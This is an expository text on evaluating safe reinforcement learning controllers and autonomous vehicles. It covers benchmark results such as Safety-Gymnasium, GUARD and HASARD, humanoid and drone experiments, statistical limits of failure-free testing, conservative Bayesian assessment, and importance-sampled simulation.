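Most experiments in safe reinforcement learning take place in simulators. A simulator provides the exact position of every obstacle, so researchers can count violations that a real vehicle's sensors would miss. They run several algorithms on a shared set of tasks, called a *benchmark*, and compare each algorithm's reward with its cost.

### A robot among danger zones

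OpenAI released Safety Gym, a widely used benchmark, in 2019, and *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended it. In a typical task, a simulated robot drives to a goal, which moves once the robot reaches it. Circles on the floor, called *hazards*, lie in between. The robot can drive through them, but each step inside one usually adds a cost of 1. Other tasks add pillars, fragile vases or moving objects.

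An episode typically lasts 1,000 steps, and the usual budget is an average cost of 25 per episode. Researchers train each algorithm for millions of steps and repeat the training with a few random *seeds*. A seed initializes the random-number generator, so each seed gives the network different initial weights and experiences. The usual graph plots average cost against training steps, with a shaded band for the variation between seeds. An algorithm meets the budget if its curve ends at or below 25.

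This curve describes a training method, but a product contains one trained network. Suppose that four seeds produce networks with an average cost of 10 and the fifth produces one with 80. The method's average is 24, which is within the budget, but a product that used the fifth network would have an average cost more than three times the budget.

### One row of results

In RacecarButton1, one of Ji and colleagues' tasks, a small racing car has to touch a series of buttons as they light up. Ji and colleagues trained eight constrained algorithms and one unconstrained algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard policy-gradient method). They report each cost as a multiple of the budget, but the table lists absolute costs.

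| Algorithm | Average cost (budget 25) | Reward (PPO = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 343 | 1.00 |
| RCPO | 30 | −0.07 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 44 | −0.02 |
| PCPO | 46 | 0.02 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 49 | −0.01 |
| CPPO-PID | 52 | −0.16 |
| CPO (Constrained Policy Optimization) | 61 | 0.00 |
| FOCOPS | 84 | −0.10 |
| CUP | 131 | 0.00 |

In this row, one of the worst, all eight constrained algorithms exceeded the budget and earned about as much reward as a car that never moved. In PointGoal1, where a simpler robot drives to goals, four of the eight exceeded the budget, by 5% to 50%. In AntPush1, where a four-legged robot pushes a box, seven of the eight have a cost of 0.00. But Ji and colleagues report cost as a fraction of the budget, rounded to two decimals, so 0.00 could still mean one unsafe step in every eight episodes.

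They also write that all the constrained algorithms stayed within the limit in the velocity tasks, where a robot must not move too fast. This is true only of the average over the six tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian's cost averaged 0.98 times the limit over all six, but it was 2.38 times the limit for the simulated humanoid. The other five robots' good results would not help a certifier assess the humanoid.

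The name of an algorithm is also a poor guide to how safe the trained network will be. Ji and colleagues compared their own version of FOCOPS with the original code on a task in which a car presses buttons. The average cost was 30 with their version and 150 with the original, but the original earned far more reward. A developer who cites a published result for an algorithm would therefore have to show that the product uses the same code and settings, and would still need to test the trained network.

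### Asking for zero

If costs are never negative, an average cost of exactly zero means that violations have zero probability. If algorithms could meet a budget of zero, limiting the average cost would therefore be equivalent to limiting the probability of a violation.

In *GUARD*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested seven constrained algorithms with a cost budget of zero on robots ranging from a simple wheeled one to arms, drones and humanoids. They averaged each result over two seeds. When the simple robot had to reach goals among eight hazards, the average cost per episode was 7.5 without a constraint, 3.2 with Constrained Policy Optimization, 2.5 with TRPO-Lagrangian and 2.2 with the best algorithm. Average costs were much closer to zero on some drone tasks, including one at 0.005.

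One method, the *safety layer*, predicts the cost of the action that the network proposes and changes the action if the prediction is too high. On a four-legged robot, this raised the average cost from 8 to 46. Zhao and colleagues explain that the layer approximates an action's effect as linear, which works for simple robots but not for one with many joints.

*AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) investigated why algorithms miss a zero budget. With a budget of 0.5, both Constrained Policy Optimization and PPO-Lagrangian brought the average cost down to about 0.5, but neither reached zero when the budget was zero. The cost tends to oscillate around the limit during training, and because it cannot go below zero, any oscillation around a limit of zero takes it over the limit.

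With a budget of −1 instead of zero, Constrained Policy Optimization stopped violating the constraint but lost much of its reward. PPO-Lagrangian hardly changed, because its penalty grows whenever the cost is above the budget, and with a budget of zero the cost was already above it almost all the time.

In experiments by He and colleagues, a second cost penalized the robot for being close to a hazard, before it reached one. With this cost, both PPO-Lagrangian and Constrained Policy Optimization reached zero violations in most settings, though with less reward. On a four-legged robot, only PPO-Lagrangian did, because Constrained Policy Optimization never learned the task. A tiny neural network with 41 adjustable parameters computed the second cost. To find this network, the researchers started with 50 random versions, trained robots with each, kept the best 10%, altered those at random and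 repeated the process.

The robots still exceeded the zero budget for the two costs combined because they continued to enter the margin around the hazards. This was harmless, since they no longer entered the hazards themselves. Safety engineers use the same idea when they require a vehicle to slow down well before it reaches a person. A margin set by hand at three times the original size also gave zero violations, but He and colleagues found that it earned less reward than the one found by their search.

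### Learning from camera images

The robots in these experiments mostly receive distances to nearby objects, which makes their task easier than that of a vehicle with cameras. In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) built six tasks on the engine of the video game Doom. The controller sees only a small colour image from its own viewpoint, and each episode lasts one minute, or 2,100 steps. They trained each algorithm for 500 million steps with five seeds.

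In one task, the controller fires rockets at fast-moving targets and should avoid harming neutral bystanders. At the easiest level, unconstrained PPO ended with an average cost of 41, PPO-Lagrangian with 5.6 and PPOPID with 5.0, so even the PPOPID policy still harmed bystanders. PPOPID sets the penalty weight using the current excess cost, the accumulated past excess and the rate of change. In Tomilin and colleagues' experiments, it met the cost budgets most consistently and usually earned more reward than the other methods that met them.

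Tomilin and colleagues chose the default budgets by experiment, aiming to make them hard to meet but leave some room for error. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it means a budget reflects how hard it is for algorithms to meet, not how much harm anyone should tolerate. Tomilin and colleagues also provide versions of the tasks in which any violation has immediate consequences.

Perception accounted for part of the difficulty. In a task where the controller climbs down into a cave, reward rose by 34% when PPO also received the distance to every point in the image. In another task, PPOPID earned 21% more reward at a similar cost when each type of object had its own colour. A test that gives the controller perfect distances to obstacles would not measure this difficulty.

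### The spread from one episode to the next

Benchmark tables seldom show how cost varies between episodes, which is the difference between the steady warehouse vehicle and the erratic one. The shaded band on a graph usually shows how much the average cost differs between seeds, so it would have no width if all five seeds produced equally erratic vehicles with the same average.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, came closer to what a certifier needs by reporting numbers of constraint violations as well as averages. They tested each algorithm's final policy for 100 episodes with a budget of 25. Ji and colleagues sorted the costs recorded during training into bands from strongly safe to strongly unsafe. PPO-Lagrangian had more results at both extremes than Constrained Policy Optimization, a difference that an average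 would not show.

The mean is still a standard way to present results. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) tests a new method on Safety-Gymnasium and other tasks, and gives a mean and a plus-or-minus figure for each. The method makes the network's cost estimates more cautious where they are both uncertain and high. Its mean cost was 5.05 ± 1.27 in a task with a car and many hazards, and 6.01 ± 2.13 and 6.32 ± 2.23 in two button-pressing tasks. If the value of 5 that the paper attaches to these tasks is the budget, the method exceeded it in all three, though narrowly in the first. In the easier button task, its cost was nearly 40% lower than an unconstrained algorithm's but about the same as that of an ordinary constrained algorithm, which earned less reward.

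A small test can badly misjudge an erratic controller. The erratic warehouse vehicle takes 1,000 unsafe steps on one trip in 40, so its true average is 25 per trip. In a test of ten trips, it has a 78% chance of having no bad trips, which gives a measured average of zero. A single bad trip raises the measured average to 100, so a ten-trip test can never give the true figure.

### A humanoid and a drone

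In experiments published in November 2026, Mestres and colleagues at Caltech went further than most benchmarks by plotting the share of episodes with at least one violation, which a chance constraint limits directly, and by testing the trained policies on real robots.

They trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to do three things, with limits on its posture:

- *Walking.* The hips had to stay at least 67 centimetres above the ground. The body could tilt by up to 20 degrees sideways and 29 degrees forwards or backwards, and the pressure under the feet had to stay centred within the area they enclosed.
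- *Squatting.* The hips had to stay at least 40 centimetres above the ground.
- *Crawling.* The hips and head had to stay below 20 centimetres. Training began with a limit of 30 centimetres and tightened it gradually.

In a fourth task, a small Crazyflie drone had to fly to a target that moved every five seconds while staying at least 10 centimetres from obstacles and from the edge of the arena. Some obstacles flew towards it. Each episode lasted 10 seconds. The intended limit on unsafe episodes was 10% for the humanoid and 5% for the drone.

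Their algorithm checks every change to the network during training. PPO proposes a change ξ to the network's weights, and the algorithm accepts it only if

αV + g·ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0

Here V is the amount by which the expected cost exceeds its limit, so it is negative when the policy is within the limit. The term g·ξ estimates how the change would affect the cost, and the last term discourages large changes. If the policy is within its limit, an update may use only a small part of the remaining room, at most about 1.5% for the drone. If the policy is over the limit, the update has to lower the cost. When PPO's proposal fails the check, the algorithm looks for the nearest change that passes.

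A direct limit on the probability of an unsafe episode tended to stall learning, so training used a cumulative cost instead. For the humanoid, which acts 50 times a second, an unsafe step costs 0.9998 and a safe one earns a credit of at most 0.0002. At the maximum credit, it takes about 5,000 safe steps, or ten full episodes, to offset one unsafe step. The credit shrinks as the robot approaches the edge of the safe region, which encourages it to keep a margin, much like the added cost in AutoCost.

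In simulation, with five seeds per task, the new algorithm had far fewer unsafe episodes than plain PPO in all the humanoid tasks. This is a weak comparison, since plain PPO was not penalized for violating the limits. For squatting, Mestres and colleagues added stronger competitors. Their algorithm earned more reward than Constrained Policy Optimization and very similar reward to PPO-Lagrangian, and it was safer than both. PPO with a fixed penalty for violations did about as well as the new algorithm when the penalty was the right size, but that size varied greatly between tasks, and Mestres and colleagues saw no clear way to choose it in advance. The new algorithm's main advantage over a well-chosen penalty was therefore that it needed less tuning. For the drone, PPO did have safety penalties but still traded safety for reward, and larger penalties made its training unstable.

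The policies then ran on the real humanoid and drone without further training. During training, the researchers had randomly varied friction, delays, sensor errors and other conditions in the simulator. The real drone avoided approaching obstacles and stayed inside the arena. Mestres and colleagues present the hardware results through videos and descriptions, and give no failure rate over a stated number of trials. These results show that a policy trained this way can work outside the simulator, but not how often it would fail.

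The mathematical guarantees do not fill this gap, because the experiments departed from the theorem in several ways. They used too few episodes per update, and the updates were larger than the theorem allows. The estimates of cost and reward were biased because they relied on learned predictions and other common shortcuts, and no one has a tight bound on that bias. The analysis also does not cover the gradual tightening of the limit for crawling.

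The experiments also used a discount factor of 0.99, which leaves no guarantee for the drone's 1,000-step episodes. For the humanoid's 500-step episodes, the correction κ is about 30, so the intended 10% limit becomes 300%, which also provides no guarantee. The evidence that these robots were safe is therefore experimental, and its strength depends on how many episodes the researchers ran.

### A hundred episodes without a failure

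Suppose a developer runs a finished policy for 100 independent episodes and sees no violation. As with the test distance for false braking, the 95% upper limit is the failure chance p at which this result would have a probability of only 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

With ten-second episodes, a limit of 3% would allow more than ten failures an hour. The result is weak because 100 such episodes add up to less than 17 minutes of operation.

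| Episodes without a failure | 95% upper limit per episode | Failures per hour, with ten-second episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 93 |
| 100 | 3% | 11 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.001 |

If a test records no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of failure per episode is roughly 3 divided by the number of episodes. The warehouse vehicle's trips last 100 seconds, so 100 trips without a failure would still be consistent with a rate of about one failure per hour of driving.

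Training takes much longer than this. The humanoid's walking policy needed about 520 million simulated steps, or 2,900 hours. These hours do not count as a test, because the policy kept changing and made many mistakes. Even if the finished policy walked for another 2,900 hours without a violation, the 95% upper limit on its violation rate would be about one per 1,000 hours. The EU's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is 10,000 times lower. However, violations are not comparable to deaths, since the humanoid leaning too far counts as a violation.

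The calculation also assumes that the test episodes resemble real use. If a simulator has no crouching workers, even a million flawless episodes provide no evidence of how the agent would behave around them.

### What the benchmarks are for

The researchers do not offer their benchmarks as a way to certify products. Zhao and colleagues built theirs because the variety of algorithms and tasks had made comparison difficult. Ji and colleagues caution that results from their simulator may transfer poorly to complex, safety-critical applications, and note that they have not fully covered the constraints that arise when people and machines work together. Tomilin and colleagues say their tasks are a foundation for research and are not meant to reproduce the full complexity of real applications.

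Frequent failures make it easier to compare algorithms on a benchmark. If one algorithm fails in 2% of episodes and another in 1%, then 2,000 episodes of each should give about 40 failures against 20, which is a clear difference. If the rates were two and one in a billion, the same comparison would take 20 billion episodes of each. Researchers could not tell which algorithm was better if every algorithm on the benchmark were as safe as a certified machine.

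The eight types of constraint in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark all concern objects or areas that the robot should avoid touching or entering. Zhao and colleagues write that these types "comprehensively cover the safety requirements encountered in real-world applications", but none resembles the sliding pallet or the loading gate on the warehouse vehicle's hazard list.

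## Testing by hours of operation and by simulation

A benchmark of a hundred episodes can easily miss a failure that happens once an hour. To find rarer failures, a developer can run finished machines for much longer in real warehouses or on real roads and count the dangerous ones.

### Three divided by the rate

The calculation is the same as for the false-braking distance, with hours in place of kilometres. If λ is the limit on dangerous failures per hour, the number of failure-free hours T follows from

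e^(−λT) = 0.05

T = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, T is 30 million hours. One machine running day and night would need about 3,400 years to accumulate that many hours, and 1,000 machines would need about 3.4 years.

| Limit per hour | Where such a limit appears | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 machines running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | Upper edge of PL d for machinery | 3 million | 4 months |
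| 10⁻⁷ | EU's indicative figure for deaths | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | ASIL D hardware in cars | 300 million | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | Catastrophic failures of aircraft | 3 billion | 340 years |

To show that a machine meets the hardware limits, manufacturers calculate its failure rate from data on relays, sensors and chips instead of running the machine for centuries. These kinds of parts have already run for billions of hours in other products. Nobody has such data for the trained weights of a new neural network.

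The "95% confidence" of this test means that a machine over the limit had less than a 5% chance of passing, not that the machine has a 95% chance of meeting the limit. A machine that only just meets the limit would almost always fail too. Even a machine ten times better than the limit has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30 million hours, so a developer who wants to pass has to build a machine much safer than the limit requires.

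### After a failure, and after an update

A developer can plan a longer test that allows one failure. The chance of at most one failure is e^(−λT)(1 + λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 4.74. For a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the test then takes 47 million hours. Allowing two failures raises this to 63 million hours. Longer tests are less likely to reject a good machine. A machine with a failure rate one-tenth of the limit has only an 8% chance of failing the 47-million-hour test.

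As with the false-braking test, the developer has to choose the version of the test in advance. If a failed 30-million-hour test could be extended to 47 million hours, a machine exactly at the limit would have about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

Testing for several hazards does not always take more hours than testing for one. If a fleet runs for 30 million hours without a dangerous failure of any kind, this supports a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for each hazard and for all of them together. But if ten hazards share the limit and the developer wants direct evidence for each share, the test must be ten times longer, as it was for false braking. Testing for a particular operating condition can also take more hours, because only the hours driven in that condition count. If a quarter of the 30 million hours were at night, those 7.5 million hours support a limit of only 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour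 of night driving.

Software updates are a bigger problem, because the calculation applies to one unchanged version. If a new version comes out every month, 1,000 machines running nonstop collect about 730,000 hours before the count returns to zero. That supports a limit of only 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Reaching 10⁻⁷ per hour within the month would take 41,000 machines.

### A million years of testing

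Software engineers reached these conclusions decades before driverless cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer whose probability of failing on a ten-hour flight must be at most 10⁻⁹, which requires a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for one such computer to fail, or 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 of them.

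They also calculated the error probability this allows for each decision. The computer reads its inputs ten times a second, so it makes 360,000 decisions per flight, and the probability of getting each one wrong must be at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. The warehouse vehicle also decides ten times a second. If each wrong decision counts as a dangerous failure, a limit of 10⁻⁷ such failures per hour allows one wrong decision in 360 billion.

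Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to estimate how long it would take to reach such rates by repeatedly testing a program and fixing what fails. They predicted the final version's failure rate from the trend as bugs were removed. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug was removed and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at normal speed. Even for the program that improved fastest, finding the last bug would take tens of thousands of years.

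Running the tests faster than real time helps only when the system receives inputs infrequently. A system that receives one input an hour, tested at a tenth of a second per input, would still need 32 years of testing to reach the aircraft target. Butler and Finelli pointed out that such systems are usually not real-time controllers, and that checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it.

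Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no other information should expect after T hours without a failure. Under their assumptions, the probability of a further t hours without one is

T / (T + t)

The probability that the system survives a further period without failure is one half when that period is as long as the failure-free period already observed. After 1,000 failure-free hours, an observer should give even odds that the next 1,000 will also be failure-free. Giving even odds on a billion failure-free hours requires observing a billion such hours first.

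They also found that debugging gives diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and the remaining ones rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing a fault can introduce a worse one, so the observer cannot assume the new version is at least as good as the old.

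According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing when validating software at SIL 4, its strictest level, but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that they had never set a fixed lower limit on the failure probability that testing can support. Some readers had taken the 1993 papers to set one at 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. The failure probability a developer can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing the developer can do. A simple emergency stop, for example, is easier to test than a program that drives through a city.

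### Driving to safety

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to cars in 2016 for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. American drivers had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to support various claims with 95% confidence:

| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
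|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than the human rate, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Better than humans, if the true rate is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row also requires an 80% chance that the test detects the improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive the first distance in the "deaths" column and about 500 years to drive the last. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, the required distance would be 215 billion miles.

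At 25 miles per hour, driving the 275 million miles takes 11 million hours. This is less than the 30 million hours needed for the EU's figure because the American death rate is higher, at 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour when converted at that speed.

The crash column is much more encouraging, because a company can learn its crash rate within a few years. But that rate is useful evidence about deaths only if the ratio of crashes to deaths is known. The two can diverge, as with the delivery vehicle that touched fewer kerbs after retraining but hit pedestrians.

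The calculation also treats the car, the roads and the human benchmark as constant, but American road deaths fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system safety mailing list in December 2025, one contributor agreed that such assumptions are normally wrong but defended the calculation as a best case, since a claim is overoptimistic if the miles do not support it even when nothing changes. The same contributor objected that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything known about a car except its mileage, although nobody would put a driverless car on the road without other reasons to trust it.

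### Giving credit for earlier evidence

*Conservative Bayesian inference* takes account of reasons for confidence other than test results without giving them too much weight. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a *prior*, a complete description of how likely the assessor thinks each possible failure rate is, and updates it with test results. When the test produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify. In the conservative method, the assessor makes only one or two statements, such as "I am 90% confident that the design target has been met". The calculation then uses the prior that gives the least confidence among all those that fit the statements.

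Zhao, Salako and colleagues worked through an example with Kalra and Paddock's numbers in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). The claim to be tested is that a driverless car causes at most p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile, the rate for human drivers. The company designed the car to be a hundred times safer than that, so its target is ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. Before road testing, the assessor believes with probability θ that the car meets this target.

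With no deaths, the worst prior has only two possibilities. Either the car's rate is exactly ε, with probability θ, or it is just above p, with probability 1 − θ. A much more dangerous car would probably have killed someone during the test, so the hardest bad car to detect is one that barely exceeds the limit. After n miles without a death, the odds that the car is good are

θ / (1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n)

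The assessor wants 95% confidence, which is odds of 19 to 1. If θ is 90%, the odds start at 9 to 1, so the miles only have to multiply them by 19/9, or about 2.1:

n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) = 0.747 / (1.08 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles

This is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. If θ is only 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the car needs 476 million miles. At even odds it needs 273 million, almost the same as the classical figure.

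Most of the final confidence in the 69-million-mile case comes from the starting belief, since the driving only raises it from 90% to 95%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this belief could rest on a separate safety system that stops the car when the learned part goes wrong and is simple enough to verify by conventional methods. If the assessor's 90% rests on little more than the company's reputation, the saving of 206 million miles is not real. The method also cannot support a claim better than the design target, however many miles the car drives, unless the assessor has further evidence.

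If a death occurs during testing, this method requires more miles than a conventional analysis. For a limit of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per mile, the conventional rule for one failure gives 4.74 / (4.12 × 10⁻⁹), or 1.15 billion miles. Zhao and colleagues get 3.9 billion, even for an assessor who was 90% confident at the start that the car met the target. The assessor had allowed that a car meeting the target might cause only one death in 10¹⁵ miles. If cars that meet the target are that safe, a single death is strong evidence that this car does not meet it.

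The method can also carry evidence over from one software version to the next. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure is more than the old version needed from the start, because the assessor's only stated belief about the new version is that it is probably no worse. Evidence that the new version meets the design target would reduce this number. For a learned controller, 99% confidence in "no worse" would be hard to justify after retraining.

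### A record that leaves out the kind of failure

In August 2026, Salako and Muhammad showed that such calculations can be too optimistic when the records are not detailed enough. They considered a monitor that watches a driverless car's plans and either allows each one or intervenes. The monitor can mistakenly intervene when there is no danger or allow a dangerous plan, and some logs record that a mistake occurred but not which kind.

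The missing detail makes no difference until the first mistake, but after that it can matter a great deal. In their example, the assessor is initially 90% confident that the monitor is wrong in at most about one decision in 10 billion. The monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then a mistake. To regain 95% confidence, an assessor who takes into account which kind of mistake it was needs about 10 trillion further correct decisions, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor with the less detailed log would ask for.

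An assessor whose log records the type of each mistake asks for more evidence because the log rules out more possibilities. An accurate monitor might make almost all its mistakes in one direction, such as braking unnecessarily. In that case, a missed danger would count heavily against the monitor being accurate. The calculation cannot take this into account if the log omits the type of mistake. If the assessor cannot set a lower limit on how often each type of mistake occurs, no amount of further success restores the assessor's confidence.

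Salako and Muhammad's remedy is to repeat the calculation for every possible combination of types and use the lowest confidence. Their example is illustrative and does not estimate how often the monitor's mistakes would lead to crashes, but it suggests that a developer should decide what to record before the fleet starts driving, because the details may be impossible to reconstruct later.

Even a good log can leave the type of mistake unclear. When the monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows, analysts can't tell from the log whether there would have been a crash otherwise. They have to simulate what would have happened if the car had kept going, and the result depends on their assumptions about how other drivers would have behaved.

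The simplest calculations also assume that successive decisions are independent, but they are not. A car that spends a month on quiet roads may make millions of correct decisions that reveal little about how it would perform on busy roads. Salako and Muhammad modelled an assessor who has some doubt about independence. As failure-free decisions accumulate, the assessor's worst-case confidence first rises but eventually falls towards zero, because such a long run without failures could mean that the conditions were unusually easy. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that, in some cases, a few observed failures allow confidence to keep growing, possibly because they show that the test includes conditions in which the software can fail.

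### Making rare events common in a simulator

A simulator can run thousands of vehicles at once without injuring anyone, but it does not remove the problem of rarity. If a vehicle hits someone once in five million trips, a faithful simulation will show collisions at the same rate. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, describe the difficulty as the rarity of safety-critical events among a huge number of variables, such as the positions and speeds of every road user.

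*Importance sampling* makes the dangerous situations more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Let x be a situation, P(x) its probability in real operation and q(x) its probability in the simulation. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, which appeared in 2021, gives the accident probability as

P(accident) = Σ P(accident | x) · P(x)

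= Σ P(accident | x) · [P(x) / q(x)] · q(x)

≈ (1/n) Σ P(accident | xᵢ) · P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

The first two sums run over all situations. The last sum runs over n simulated trips, with situations x₁ to xₙ drawn from q. Each accident has weight P/q, so an accident in a situation that is a thousand times more common in the simulation than in reality counts as a thousandth of an accident.

Suppose that a worker steps out right in front of the warehouse vehicle on one trip in 100,000. The vehicle hits 2% of these workers and nobody else, so the true chance of a hit is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per trip. An ordinary simulation needs about 500 million trips to produce 100 hits. Now let a worker step out on half of all simulated trips. Each hit then has a weight of 10⁻⁵ / 0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁵. In 10,000 trips there will be about 5,000 such workers and 100 hits, and the estimate is

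100 × 2 × 10⁻⁵ / 10,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁷

Both simulations give the right answer with an uncertainty of about 10%, but the second needs 50,000 times fewer trips.

The saving depends on knowing which situations are dangerous. Suppose that on one trip in a million, a worker is also crouching behind a half-empty pallet, and that the vehicle hits half of those workers. The true chance of a hit is then 7 × 10⁻⁷. If the designers of the simulation did not think to make crouching workers more common, 10,000 trips have at most a 1% chance of including one. The simulated estimate will almost always be 2 × 10⁻⁷ with a small margin of error, although the true figure is more than three times as high.

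Dangerous situations are harder to list in a city than in this warehouse. An accelerated test environment published in *Nature* in 2023 addressed this by training the simulated traffic with reinforcement learning. Most moments of driving are harmless and contain no information about dangerous situations, so the researchers removed them from the training data and joined the critical moments together. They then tested a real automated vehicle on highway and urban test tracks, where it reacted to simulated vehicles around it. The evaluation took 1,000 to 100,000 times less testing than ordinary methods. If the same factors applied to the 30 million hours for a limit of 10⁻⁷, 300 to 30,000 hours would be enough. This is only an illustration, since the factor depends on the vehicle, the traffic and the kind of accident.

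The dangerous situations also depend on the controller. Researchers often use a *surrogate*, a simple substitute for the vehicle under test, to choose which situations to make more common in testing. If the real controller is a neural network with unusual weaknesses, the surrogate may lead them to choose the wrong situations. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) covers ways to adapt the surrogate. Retraining raises the problem again, because the new network may fail in situations the old one handled well.

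### Searches that find failures but no rate

Other methods search for situations in which the vehicle crashes. Engineers call this *falsification*, because one crash disproves the claim that the vehicle always meets a safety requirement. A search program might vary a pedestrian's speed and when the pedestrian steps out, keep the variations that come closest to a crash, and vary those further.

Such a search is good for finding things to fix, but the share of its tests that end in a crash is not a crash rate. *Research on the Physics–Intelligence Hybrid Theory Based Dynamic Scenario Library Generation* reports tests of a simulated car with cruise control and emergency braking. The car had an accident in 5% of tests when the scenarios were mostly ones selected as critical, 125 times the 0.04% when scenarios were drawn at random from the whole set. The lower figure is not a rate for real traffic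 either, because the random draw made every scenario equally likely, and some scenarios are more common than others on real roads.

A search can also produce crashes that no vehicle could avoid, for example by making another car swerve into the tested vehicle's path at the last moment. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) examines who was responsible for each failure. Knowing this helps a developer decide which failures to fix, though a certifier may still want a vehicle to avoid some crashes that another driver causes.

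According to *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026), falsification often scales poorly to many interacting vehicles and tends to rely on a few variables chosen by hand, while rare-event simulation commonly assumes simplified models of traffic, which can make it less realistic. The paper proposes a method that searches directly among the paths vehicles could take, but penalizes traffic that departs too far from a normal pattern. The penalty uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as the search favours situations that are unlikely in normal traffic.

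This penalty keeps the search close to the researchers' model of normal traffic. If that model never includes a crouching worker, a low divergence is no evidence that the simulated traffic is realistic.

### How far to trust a simulated rate

All these methods give a rate that is only as accurate as the frequencies and models that go into it. Errors can enter the importance sampling formula in two places. If workers step out on three trips in 100,000 rather than one, the true chance of a hit is three times the estimate. If the simulated brakes work better on a dusty floor than the real ones, P(accident | x) is too low. Running more simulated trips reduces the statistical uncertainty in the estimate but corrects neither error.

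Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point in 2011. Fast computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so the number of test hours was no longer the main limit. The doubt was now about the test equipment and the program that checks each result for failure. If that program does not recognize a near miss, running more simulated hours will not reveal it.

One way to measure the gap between simulation and reality is to compare simulated traffic with records of real traffic. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* does this for a single roundabout. The simulated drivers crashed 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ times per kilometre, and the real ones 1.21 × 10⁻⁴ times. The types and severity of the simulated crashes also matched police reports from 2016 to 2020. These matches are much better evidence than a realistic appearance. A certifier would still want to know whether the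 researchers had used the same crash records to tune the simulator, since a match would then be weaker evidence.

The comparison also concerns people driving among other people, so it does not show how pedestrians and drivers would react to a driverless car, which may hesitate or brake where a person would not. And one crash per 8,300 kilometres is very frequent by a certifier's standards.

Rarer events take far more driving to check. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, measuring any rate to within 20% takes about 96 events. At the roundabout's crash rate, that many crashes would occur in roughly 800,000 kilometres of traffic, which many roundabouts carry in a year. For deaths, their table gives 8.8 billion miles. Checking a simulated death rate directly against real driving would therefore require the same mileage that the simulation was meant to replace.

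Developers can check a simulator against real driving only for events that happen often enough, such as hard braking, close passes and minor crashes. If a simulator predicts one hard braking every ten hours, about 960 hours of real driving would be enough to check that rate to within 20%. A large mismatch would show that the simulator is wrong, at least about braking. Close agreement would make its other predictions more believable, but developers would still be relying on the simulator to get from the rate of hard braking to the rate of deaths.

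Testing the real vehicle on a track reduces how much has to be modelled. In the 2023 experiments, the vehicle had real brakes, tyres and steering, but the surrounding traffic existed only in software. The experiments therefore tested the brakes more directly than the cameras' ability to recognize another vehicle.

Any remaining doubt about the simulator belongs in the claim itself. Suppose a simulation gives a rate of 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, and an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that it missed something important and that the true rate is 10⁻⁵. The rate the assessor should expect is then

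0.99 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁷

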